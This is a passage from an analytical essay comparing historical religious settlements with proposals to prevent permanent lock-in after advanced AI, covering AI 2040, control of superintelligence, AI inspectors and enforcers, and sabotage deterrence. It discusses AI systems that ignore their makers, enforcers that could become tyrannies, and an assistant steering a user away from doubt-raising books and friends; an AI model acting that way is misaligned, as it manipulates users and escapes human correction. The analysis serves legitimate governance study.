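The most detailed proposal for division is in the epilogue of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 that its forecasters call a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and the epilogue describes how humanity then divides the resources of space. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept this material out of the main text because auctions of galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington.

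*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes and criticises the epilogue's terms. A set of Universal Rights applies everywhere, and people receive claims on space resources. They can sell these claims for assets on Earth, so people who were rich before AGI could end up owning many galaxies. In the epilogue, this is acceptable because even the poorest would be rich by the standards of 2026. The epilogue also mentions a plan to reserve 10% of the resources for people who behaved altruistically.

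A religious or political movement could use such claims to settle a region of space and run it by its own rules. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. Another replied that the scenario bans slavery and torture everywhere and could add a right to leave. This commenter thought the obvious alternative was an all-out struggle between ideologies that something worse than liberalism might win. The commenter added that people used to fight wars over religion all the time, and that agreeing to "live-and-let live" had worked better than most other deals.

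A critic responded by citing Afghanistan. The withdrawal of American troops was terrible for the country's women, and the critic thought it would have been reasonable to stay because of this, though the war had not been about religion.

The defender of live-and-let-live judged it as a bargain between factions, by whether they stopped fighting, while the critic judged it by what happened to people living under one of them. By the critic's test, the German settlements also did badly at times, as when the Salzburg Protestants were expelled. But the Afghan example has a weakness, since American troops had fought there for twenty years without defeating the Taliban, and staying would have meant more war. The defender's history is also too favourable, since ten of the sixteen religious settlements counted in the section on how long they lasted broke down within five years.

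The forum essay instead objects that the division would be permanent. It argues that resources will determine how long people can live and think, so someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. If people expect their wealth at the arrival of AGI to fix their share forever, they will take reckless risks to get rich first and resist safety measures that delay them. The essay compares the epilogue to the sale of Soviet state companies, when ordinary Russians sold their shares cheaply and a few people gained control within a decade. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* suggests banning the sale of claims, or allocating only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leaving the rest for later generations to assign.

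Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever* (2026), are much less worried about who owns resources at first. They point out that Standard Oil and U.S. Steel had enormous early advantages, but neither dominates world markets today. Owners who cannot use a resource well tend to sell it to someone who can, and democracies can break up firms that become too powerful. They think giving everyone an equal share would split resources into pieces that are hard to use, and that clear, medium-sized property rights usually work better, even if the first to arrive gets them.

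Their examples come from economies with competitors, inventors and voters. Standard Oil lost its position partly because a court broke it up. A faction whose AI systems guarded its own galaxy might face no court and would not have to sell. If every faction guarded a galaxy this way, no single order would rule everywhere, so the factions would all be keeping a no-lock-in settlement as defined here. But most people might still live under an order nobody could change.

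### Parity

Factions can't divide everything. If one of them builds an AI system that could overpower the others, the borders between their shares no longer protect anyone. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill, explains how a project that builds superintelligence might become a world government without anyone planning it:

1. The project has to decide whose orders or which written principles the system will follow.
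2. The most obvious solution is to give the project's governing board the last word, including the power to change the principles.
3. Superintelligence may soon do nearly all economically valuable work, so whoever controls it may control the world.
4. At some point, therefore, the board decides what happens next. It may give power back to others, but that too is its own decision.

Under parity, rival factions would sit on that board and none could act without the others. MacAskill considers a fully global project and a coalition of democracies with balanced power, but he warns that any single project could end in autocracy. He also considers having one country lead, with power spread among several of its companies. Countries outside the leading project already have some influence, because firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts of the chip industry.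 These countries could withhold those supplies early in a period of rapid AI progress, which would work somewhat like a veto.

*AI 2040* describes a form of parity between the United States and China. The two governments track down an estimated 98.5% of existing AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. They limit how capable AI systems may be, and they raise that limit together at the same rate. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who accept the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

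Adding members would make the arrangement fairer but harder to run. If each member independently approved 90% of proposals, two members would both approve 81% of them, and ten members would all approve about 35%. The default when members disagree matters just as much, so a settlement would have to specify it in advance. If the limit on AI stays where it is until everyone consents to raise it, one member can block an increase. If development continues until everyone consents to stop it, the leading faction can refuse and keep its advantage.

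Joel Leibo, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and his co-authors suggested in 2025 that fewer decisions should need everyone's consent. They doubt that rational people would all agree on ethics even after ideal discussion, so they treat lasting disagreement as normal. Communities would adapt AI systems to their own customs, and authority would be spread among many overlapping bodies. This could settle a dispute about how a chatbot should discuss religion, but not whether anyone may build a system capable of conquering everyone else, because that choice affects every community.

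### Common rules

Common rules give rights to individuals wherever they live. The bans on slavery and torture in *AI 2040* are an example. According to its supplement on space, even fixing the exact limits of these bans might take careful thought by superintelligent AI, partly because nobody has settled which beings can suffer. In reply to a reader, a co-author agreed that making AI good enough at philosophy to answer such questions might be very difficult and might not happen by default.

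Goldstein and Salib propose a much fuller set of rules. They think markets and democratic government should continue indefinitely, even in a civilisation of humans and AIs spread across many planets. They imagine layers of government, with wider layers imposing weaker requirements. A planet could govern itself in detail, while the widest layer would contain only the basic rules needed for peaceful relations. Their argument for democracy most relevant to lock-in is that it corrects errors. Voters may not know which policy is best, but they can tell when things are going badly and remove the people in charge. The losers accept the result because they expect other chances to win.

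Goldstein and Salib also doubt that lock-in is as likely as Finnveden and his co-authors suggest. They note that no institution has ever had the dominance that lock-in would require. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights are designed to prevent such dominance. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious way for a dominant institution to emerge if liberal democracies are the first to build AGI.

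That condition excludes China, one of the two leading contenders. Goldstein and Salib also argue that locked-in values might not matter much, because markets can serve people well even when nobody's morals improve. A faction that saw its rival's values locked in would probably not find this reassuring. Full liberalism is a lot to ask of a one-party state or a theocracy, and a rule has to demand less if more kinds of states are to sign it.

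The philosopher Iason Gabriel, also at DeepMind, took up a similar problem in 2020, asking which values AI systems should follow. He argued that designers needed fair principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection, and did not need to discover the true morality. He borrowed Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, with human rights as a possible starting point. But Gabriel was writing about how to design AI systems, and his principles would not stop a faction from building its own system on different ones.

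### Postponement

The last form postpones some lasting choices. MacAskill recommends that new global institutions and major laws lapse after a fixed period, such as 20 years, unless their members renew them. The period could be measured in computation instead of years, so that rapid AI progress would bring the renewal forward. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living.

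MacAskill's main example is Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements. After five years they began negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. Knowing that the first terms were temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. In the settlement model, an expiry date raises v for a weak faction, since a bad bargain will not last forever.

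He also wants to delay claims on space. The sun produces about a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth, so a country or company that captured much of it could outgrow everyone else without attacking them. Governments could ban large claims or require international approval for them. The restrictions might take effect only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could also forbid travel beyond the solar system without international agreement. Forethought expects little resistance to such a clause now, because few negotiators think rapid expansion into space is likely in the next few decades.

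Some philosophers have proposed a much longer delay, a "long reflection" in which humanity would spend perhaps centuries working out what a good future is before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib object that this may require illiberal controls. Even at 3% annual growth, the world economy would be about 360 times larger after 200 years, so a society that wanted to finish reflecting before it changed that much would have to prevent ordinary growth. They add that liberal societies have already been reflecting on their values for centuries through public debate and elections.

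Delay also depends on an agreement that may not last. Alexander says the main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran, he says, lasted barely two years. He also warns about the 1.5% of chips that either government might hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using them would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *AI 2040* therefore treats the delay as something humanity must use within a decade or two.

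An expiry date can also encourage a rising faction to wait. If it expects to be much stronger in 20 years, it can accept equal terms now and refuse to renew them then. The Huguenots' garrisons faced the same danger because they were held under a renewable warrant.

### A girl who stops believing

The four forms treat individuals very differently. Suppose a girl grows up in a territory whose rulers permit only one creed, and at sixteen she stops believing in it.

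Division gives her at most a right to leave, as the Peace of Augsburg gave to dissenting subjects. To use it, she would need transport, people willing to take her in and the knowledge that other ways of life exist. If factions settled distant galaxies, the right might eventually become useless, because the expansion of the universe carries such galaxies permanently out of each other's reach. Parity gives her nothing directly, since her rulers hold the veto. Her best hope would be that another faction took up her case, as Prussia did for the Reformed of the Palatinate in 1719.

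Common rules help her most if someone can enforce them. Her rulers would probably see outside inspectors as interference with their religion, and the factions might accept only rules too weak to help her. Bans on torture and slavery do not cover a childhood spent hearing one side, or AI systems that keep believers faithful. Some commenters suggested a ban on permanent commitments by people who do not understand what they are giving up. Such a ban would cover her if anyone could define it precisely enough.

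Postponement leaves her where she is. It only keeps open the possibility that later rulers will be more lenient.

### A faction that arrives late

A group that forms after the settlement is in the position of the Reformed in Germany between 1555 and 1648. In a settlement over advanced AI, such groups could include AI systems with their own goals.

They would do worst under a complete division, because others would already own everything. Assigning distant space in stages would leave something for them. However, a commenter on the forum essay noted that people could win a larger share of later rounds by cloning themselves. The essay's author suggested treating all clones of one person as a single claimant, and argued that forcing other offspring to share one's aims might violate the Universal Rights. Whoever ran the next round would still have to decide whether two minds were copies, and that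 decision could determine who receives a galaxy.

Common rules have a related problem. In an ordinary democracy, a new movement can found a party and win votes. But people can produce AIs cheaply and shape their preferences, so if every AI could vote, whoever bought the most computing power could decide an election. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying votes to AIs that only carry out someone else's wishes and capping the combined vote share of AIs with wishes of their own. These limits would protect humans but make it harder for an AI faction to gain equal standing.

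Parity favours the founders even more, because they can veto new members and have a reason to, since each new veto weakens their own. In the two-government version, a country that became powerful in 2035 would have no obvious way to move from observer to full member. Postponement suits latecomers best, as long as they can actually take part in the later decision.

### A creed that must convert others

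How well a settlement can accommodate a creed depends largely on whether the creed requires its followers to persuade other people or to force them. Common rules can accommodate missionaries who only preach, as long as listeners may refuse and members may leave. Dividing territory among factions may shut these missionaries out, because a faction could close its territory to outside ideas, much as the Augsburg treaty let rulers do.

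Goldstein and Salib see preaching as protection against moral stagnation. An evangelist who talks to strangers may be persuaded by one of them. A visionary who retreats into the desert avoids this risk, but his beliefs may die with him. They conclude that open exchange should win in the long run if isolation is a competitive disadvantage. Division could remove that disadvantage, since a faction that owned a galaxy and had AI to do its work could stay isolated for a very long time without dying out.

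No form of settlement fully satisfies people who believe their creed requires them to use force. They might accept parity to stop rivals from suppressing them, or postponement if they expected to be stronger later, but either arrangement would only be a modus vivendi in Rawls's sense. Delay may also seem very harmful to them if they believe that everyone who dies in the meantime is damned. A settlement could include such people only if the other factions remained able to restrain them, or if they changed their minds about force, as most churches eventually did.

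### Whether a ban on lock-in should be permanent

Factions that agreed to prevent lock-in would also have to decide how long the agreement should last. MacAskill argued in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* that a society may need to make some institutions permanent to keep its other choices open. This resembles the old question of whether a tolerant society should tolerate people who want to end toleration.

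This appears to contradict his advice to make commitments temporary. If a ban on lock-in came up for renewal every 20 years and had a 95% chance of passing each time, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten renewals and about an 8% chance of surviving the fifty needed to last a thousand years. A faction that wanted to take over would need to succeed only once. So a ban that must last that long cannot depend on renewals unless each one is almost certain to pass.

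The two positions are consistent if the rule depends on what happens when an agreement lapses. People can allocate space resources differently once a temporary grant runs out, but if a ban on permanent conquest runs out, the next conquest may be irreversible. Factions could therefore put expiry dates on powers and shares of resources, but not on the ban itself.

Jefferson's argument can be used against even this limited permanence, because the first generation would still bind all later ones. The best reply is that the ban takes from each generation only the power to rule its successors. But the ban would be hard to apply, because constitutions, new colonies and widely used AI systems all shape later people's choices to some degree, and somebody would have to decide which of them counted as lock-in. A body with the sole right to interpret a permanent ban could do as much damage as Ferdinand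 II did in 1629 with his reading of the Peace of Augsburg.

Enforcement raises the same problem more sharply, because an institution strong enough to prevent every takeover is close to having the dominance that makes lock-in possible. In *AI 2040*, governments give AI systems final control over weapons, including nuclear missiles, once they are very certain that these systems share human aims. Presidents and party leaders still make policy, but the AI systems refuse to help anyone who attempts a coup. One reader asked how people could be sure that no hidden flaws remained. If one did, people might be unable to correct it, because they would have handed over the means to do so.

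A ban on lock-in would also burden some factions more than others. Some religious movements believe that God intended their order to last forever, and some political movements believe that history is leading to a permanent order of their own. Both would have to accept, at least in practice, that nobody may make an order permanent by force. Liberals would give up much less, since they already expect governments to change.

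Existing constitutions make some rules hard to change without making them strictly permanent. The American Bill of Rights, which Goldstein and Salib offer as a model, puts certain rights beyond the reach of an ordinary majority, but a much larger majority can amend it. Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, but it allows the German people to replace it with a new constitution that they freely adopt.

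Factions could borrow from the religious settlements by allowing changes to a ban on lock-in only if all of them agreed. No single faction could then lift the ban to establish its own rule. But the factions could still agree to lock out everyone else, as the Catholics, Lutherans and Reformed agreed in 1648 that the Empire would allow no other religion.

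## Whether advanced AI removes what held the settlements together

The fourth premise is that what held the religious settlements together would also be present with advanced AI. Winners in the wars of religion seldom kept everything they had won, so breaking a treaty brought uncertain gains. Power usually shifted slowly, which gave the weakening side time to adjust. Convictions could soften from one generation to the next, and after 1648 two foreign powers, France and Sweden, had a duty to defend the terms. Advanced AI threatens most of these conditions, though it might provide a better guarantor than either country.

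### Victories that nobody can reverse

Suppose a faction has joined a no-lock-in settlement and is thinking of cheating. It would secretly build an AI system that could overpower the others. The attempt has a chance q of succeeding, and success is worth 1. If it fails, the others find out and punish the faction, which ends up with w. Cheating pays if

q + (1 − q)w > v

where v is the value of the settlement, as in the two-faction model. If v is 0.6 and w is 0.3, the two sides of the formula are equal when q is 3/7, or about 0.43. A faction that puts its chances at 40% keeps its word, and one that puts them at 45% breaks it. The table shows how this threshold changes with the punishment and the value of the settlement.

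| Value of a failed attempt (w) | Threshold for q if the settlement is worth 0.6 | Threshold for q if the settlement is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, after a mild punishment | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| 0, as bad as the rival's lock-in | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The formula values success at 1 because a lock-in lasts, but religious victories often did not. Charles V lost in 1552 much of what he had won in 1547, and Ferdinand II gave up his Edict of Restitution after six years. If a victory lasts with probability r, and a winner whose gains collapse ends up with w, like a cheat who fails, the threshold becomes 3/7 divided by r. If half of all victories last, a faction needs an 86% chance of winning before cheating is worthwhile. If fewer than three in seven last, cheating is never worthwhile. With a lock-in, r is close to 1, so the threshold falls back to about 0.43.

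Religious conflicts also carried the risk of permanent loss. Protestants never recovered their position in Bohemia after 1620, and the Polish Brethren never recovered theirs in Poland. Believers also thought damnation was forever, and they still signed treaties with heretics. But after the defeats in Bohemia and Poland, Protestant states elsewhere still had their own armies and room for exiles. A global lock-in would leave no such places.

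Another reply, that factions will be more careful because they fear permanent defeat, is only partly true. The fear matters only if a failed attempt at lock-in could let a rival win, for instance by setting off an open race. Suppose a faction rates its own lock-in at 10 points, the settlement at 5 and a failed attempt at 3. If failure can't let the rival win, the faction gains on average by trying whenever its chance of success is above 2/7, or about 0.29, however much it fears the rival's lock-in. If failure carries a 10% chance of the rival's lock-in, the threshold rises to 0.32 for a faction that rates that outcome at 0, and to 0.69 for one that rates it at −90.

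The more a faction dreads permanent defeat, the more it also risks by keeping the treaty. If the second faction thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival will cheat and succeed, keeping the treaty is worth only a quarter of a point to it (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 90). Even a failed attempt to cheat, at 3 points, would be better if it stopped the rival and carried no other risk. Fear of permanent defeat therefore strengthens a settlement when the parties can watch each other closely and undermines it when they can't.

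A cheat also has to trust its own AI system, and a secret project would have fewer outsiders to test its work. Suppose a faction has a 60% chance of winning, and let v be 0.6 and w 0.3 again. Cheating is worth 0.72, so the faction cheats. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that the winning system ignores its makers, which the faction would consider as bad as a rival's lock-in. Cheating is then worth 0.54, so the faction does better to keep the treaty. This protection would disappear once researchers learned to control such systems reliably, and it would not restrain a faction that did not believe in the danger.

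Readers raised a version of this difficulty in the comments on *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined researchers discovering how to build superintelligence with little computing power, and both governments learning of it. Each could then secretly run many such systems. The deal would survive only if each government was so convinced of the danger that it refused to run them, even knowing that the other might. The commenter did not think this impossible, but said it would require much more conviction than signing the deal.

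### A lead that grows

A settlement can also fail without anyone cheating. Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. They are evenly matched today, but A's AI programme is growing faster and will soon give it an 80% chance of winning. B can expect 0.4 from fighting now (0.5 − 0.1) but only 0.1 from fighting later (0.2 − 0.1). A might promise B a generous share, but once A is strong it can expect 0.7 from fighting (0.8 − 0.1), so it will leave B at most 0.3, whatever it promised. That is less than the 0.4 B can expect now, so B does better to fight immediately.

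This is the commitment problem that Fearon described, in which the weakening side may attack even if it expects no attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Robert Powell, an American political scientist, developed the idea further and traced the problem to large, rapid shifts in power. In this example A's chance of winning rises by 0.3, which is more than the 0.2 the two sides would together lose by fighting. If A's chance rose only to 65%, A would be willing to leave B up to 0.45, and B would have no reason to fight now for 0.4.

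A no-lock-in settlement is less flexible than a division of territory because A cannot take a larger share as it grows. If the settlement is worth 0.6 to A, A will abandon it once its chance of winning passes 70%, the same point as for the Catholic elector. B can foresee this, so it has to compare a struggle now with some years of peace followed by a struggle on much worse terms.

Most of the shifts in power the religious settlements survived were slow. The Reformed Swiss cantons outgrew their Catholic rivals over more than a century. Even if their chance of winning a war rose by 0.3 between the peace of 1531 and the war of 1656, it rose by only about 0.02 per decade. Neither side ever had to act at once or lose its chance. In Inner Austria, the archduke needed about twenty years to find new revenue and use it against the Lutheran nobles, who never fought to stop him.

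A country's lead in AI capability could grow much faster if AI systems took over the work of improving AI. Suppose one country is six months ahead of its rival and the capability of AI systems, on some measure, doubles every four months. The leader's systems are then about 2.8 times as capable as the rival's. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes them 64 times as capable.

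People disagree about how far this could go. Better algorithms may matter less if research also depends on chips, which take years of investment to produce in quantity. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter feared that researchers would publish a method efficient enough to make a system superhuman on modest hardware. Another estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, which would make a sudden breakthrough by a small laboratory unlikely. Nobody has tested either claim at the level of capability that would matter. A 64-fold lead on some measure may also give a country less military power than one might expect, since it still has to build weapons and defend its cities.

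People also disagree about how far China currently trails the United States. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two statements are compatible, because a country can be far behind in chips and close behind in AI models.

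If two governments each expect to be stronger in a few years, neither has much reason to attack or to accept binding terms now. This is the opposite of the usual commitment problem, in which the weaker party expects to become weaker still. Shared optimism may delay a settlement until one side starts to lose hope, which would also be the most dangerous time to negotiate one.

The best reply to the problem of shifting power is that a settlement can control the shift. In *AI 2040* the two governments raise the limit on AI capability together, so neither gains on the other as long as both comply. The stronger party could also hand over something it cannot easily take back, as Henry IV did when he let the Huguenots keep their garrisons. Shares in joint data centres might serve this purpose. But American policy is moving the other way. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted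 China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations can rent. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If Chinese leaders come to think these measures will work, they will face the same choice as B.

### Beliefs that an AI keeps in place

In Rawls's account, a truce becomes stable because doctrines are loose enough to change during a long peace. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, has asked what should happen when believers tell an AI to keep them faithful. For example, a man afraid of losing his faith might ask his AI assistant to steer him away from books and friends that could weaken it, and to answer each doubt with the best case for his church. If the assistant obeyed, he might never have the experiences that changed other people's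 minds, and his children might grow up with the same assistant.

The usual reply is that dogma drifts within a few centuries, even in churches that claim never to change. The Catholic Church accepted religious freedom at Vatican II in 1965, three centuries after the pope condemned the Peace of Westphalia. In 2010 the Lutheran World Federation asked the Mennonites to forgive the Lutherans' persecution of Anabaptists. Nobody planned either change, and on this view an AI would slow this drift but not stop it.

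However, the old drift depended on conditions that AI could alter. New generations replaced those who had fought the wars, and neighbours of different faiths had to deal with each other. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that human immortality, combined with AI systems that reliably pursue any goal people give them, might stabilise the world's values even if nobody tried to do so. It also describes deliberate methods. For example, an institution could put a hard question to several copies of its original AI system, which would learn about the new situation in different ways, debate it, and perhaps vote. A church in 2500 could use this method to ask its own theologians of 2030, or good imitations of them, to rule on new questions.

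These methods have drawbacks. If new arguments kept changing the systems' judgments, a cautious institution might have to shield the systems from those arguments, in the extreme case by stopping progress in philosophy. It might also have to halt technological progress, and could then be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. The paper allows that institutions which think hard about ethics might all reach similar conclusions. In that case, only institutions that refused to think about some questions could keep their values fixed. Some religious movements might willingly accept that condition, so it would do little to reassure their rivals.

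What the believer asks for also matters. If a Catholic in 1650 had told an AI to keep him faithful to the church, the AI would have had to follow the church when its teaching changed in 1965. If he had told it to keep him faithful to what he then believed, it would eventually have set him against the pope. A settlement could discourage instructions to preserve current beliefs, for example by making them lapse unless the believer renewed them after hearing the other side. But such a rule would interfere with how people practise their religion, and a party that signed a treaty to protect its faith might refuse it.

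Preserving a conviction is most dangerous when the conviction is fanatical. Work published in 2025 and 2026 on ideological fanaticism identifies three features that reinforce each other: complete certainty, a view of the world as a war between good and evil people, and a readiness to use any means. It treats such ideologies as a major cause of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of mass violence since 1800. Those ten account for about 181 million of the 266 million deaths in episodes that killed more than 100,000 people. By its own account, some of the death tolls are uncertain and some choices about how to group events are debatable. The Second World War, for example, appears as three entries.

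In the settlement model, a fanatic has a v close to 0, like the ruler who thought permitting heresy was hardly better than defeat. Some of the work's readers doubt that ideology deserves most of the blame. They argue that the Mongol and colonial conquests were at least as deadly and that lopsided power made them possible. One reply is that the strongest party's values matter more than the size of its lead, since the period after the Cold War was fairly peaceful even though American power was unrivalled. The parties to a settlement should try to stay evenly matched if imbalance is the main danger, but they should worry more about who gets close to winning if the main danger is fanaticism.

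The religious settlements did not convert the fanatics, but the stronger parties could override them, as they did in 1648. People who could not accept peace usually needed many others to fight for them, but a small group with obedient AI systems might not. If so, the parties to a settlement could no longer ignore their most determined opponents and would have to keep them from acquiring such systems.

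Fixed convictions could also help, because a faction could use the same techniques that preserve its creed to build AI systems that keep a treaty. If it let its rivals check this, it could remove much of the distrust that Dees described.

### Who would enforce the terms

*AGI and Lock-in* lists a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction among the goals that an AI-run institution could preserve. The argument does not depend on the goal, so it also applies to a settlement that forbids lock-in. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution to enforce such a settlement, and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could last as long as a tyranny could. It might also become a tyranny itself.

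AI could also make cheating easier to detect. An AI inspector could examine a rival's data centre, report only whether a training run had exceeded the agreed limit, and erase everything else it had seen, so that the inspection revealed no other secrets. Both sides would have to trust that the inspector had no hidden instructions, which would be hard if one of them had built it.

Each side could instead supply its own inspector. Suppose each inspector detects 95% of real breaches and wrongly reports a breach in 2% of honest cases, and their mistakes are independent. If both have to agree before anyone acts, they detect about 90% of breaches and almost never raise a false alarm. If either can raise the alarm, they detect 99.75% of breaches, but about 4% of honest cases end in an accusation. The choice resembles the one the Diet faced after 1648, when a veto protected each side but could also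 protect an offender. The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because systems trained on similar data would probably make some of the same mistakes.

An AI enforcer also could not leave the terms vague. At Augsburg, the Catholics and Lutherans signed clauses that each side expected to read in its own way. To act on such a clause, the AI would need a single reading, so the parties would have to agree on one in advance, which might prevent them from signing, or let the AI choose. They could limit its power to interpret the terms by having it act only on clear breaches, such as a secret data centre above a certain size, and sending everything else to negotiators.

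Other proposals rely on threats instead of a common enforcer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin by covertly damaging its training runs and, if that failed, launch cyberattacks on its power supply or bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to hide and defend. They recommend building data centres far from cities and making clear in advance how a conflict would escalate.

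In the cheating formula, threatened sabotage lowers both w and q, the chance of success. If the threshold is 0.43, a faction with a 50% chance of success would cheat, but it would not if the threat cut that chance to 30%. If losing its data centres also reduced w from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold would rise to 0.56.

*AI 2040* makes a narrower threat possible because nearly all AI chips would sit in data centres that both governments could inspect. Either could threaten to destroy chips if the other broke the agreement. Replacing them would take a long time because few firms can make them, and destroying them need not kill anyone if staff had time to leave. The threat would not cover hidden chips. Some commenters want more than inspections. One suggested that Chinese officials and researchers should work permanently in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, while both countries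 restricted the spread of new ideas for building AI.

| | Guarantors of 1648 | Threatened sabotage | AI enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A breach that talks and courts have not remedied | A project that looks like a bid for dominance | A breach of the written terms |
| When it acts | After three years | Before the project succeeds | Possibly within hours |
| Why it acts | Treaty duty and rivalry with the Habsburgs | Fear of domination | Its instructions |
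| Main weakness | A guarantor may break the terms itself | Hidden projects and false alarms | Whoever controls its instructions may rule everyone |

The guarantors of 1648 could wait three years before acting because a lost church could be given back. A rival given three years to finish a decisive AI system might be impossible to stop by the end. Sabotage avoids the delay, but no court decides whether a breach has occurred, so each state judges its rival's project for itself. AI progress is also gradual, so there may be no obvious point at which a project becomes a bid for dominance. A state may therefore strike too early and start a war over a harmless project, or wait until it can no longer stop its rival.

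Deterrence also needs rivals of comparable strength. If one state could protect its data centres and strike back without much risk, it would have little to fear from sabotage. The guarantee of 1648 outlasted Sweden's time as a great power because France, Prussia and others still had reasons to uphold the peace. Only a few states could sabotage a major AI project, so there are fewer to take over if one drops out.

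An AI enforcer might escape this problem, but only if people could keep it to its task. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes a November 2026 essay by Wang, who has since become Meta's chief AI officer. He wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. If he is right, the parties could not safely use the most capable systems as enforcers. They would need one strong enough to stop a party from cheating but weak enough for them to correct, and nobody knows whether such a system is possible.

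The agreement in *AI 2040* is not meant to last that long. One commenter on the scenario thought the agreement was valuable because it gave alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, time to get ahead of capabilities research. On that reading, it is a truce, closer to Augsburg's promise of peace until the churches reunited than to a permanent settlement.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

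During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments, the two leading AI powers, would hold a dialogue on AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's stated aims were to promote the development of AI and improve its governance, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

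The two leaders went further in Washington in September, agreeing to talks about the technology's risks and benefits, with the next round due by November, and to a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. The White House calls the talks a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that Beijing said only that it respected the American wording. According to the Greek trade publication InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House had not given a starting date for the channel or specified which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

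Bessent said in a November speech that the two governments also expected to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, as quoted by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent said that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions.

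VOA reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would check compliance or which military actions counted as major. The agreement has the same weakness as the archduke's spoken promise to the nobles of Inner Austria. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which leaves open what their successors would do.

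None of the official statements reported from these meetings addresses lock-in. They do not mention what a country may do if it gains a decisive advantage, or whether either government would promise not to make its own order permanent. Keeping humans in control would not prevent lock-in, because a human ruler could use obedient AI systems to govern the world forever. Trump also said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would probably rule out a common enforcer.

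Experts who spoke to VOA did not expect the talks to cover comprehensive AI governance, and McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. The incident channel could still help a later settlement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a government might have to warn the other if an autonomous AI agent broke into websites or other internet resources in either country. Each government would first need to require its own companies to report such incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Reporting an embarrassing failure by one of its own companies would be a small sacrifice for a government, and doing so repeatedly would give its rival some evidence of good faith at little risk to either. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit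 in Miami.
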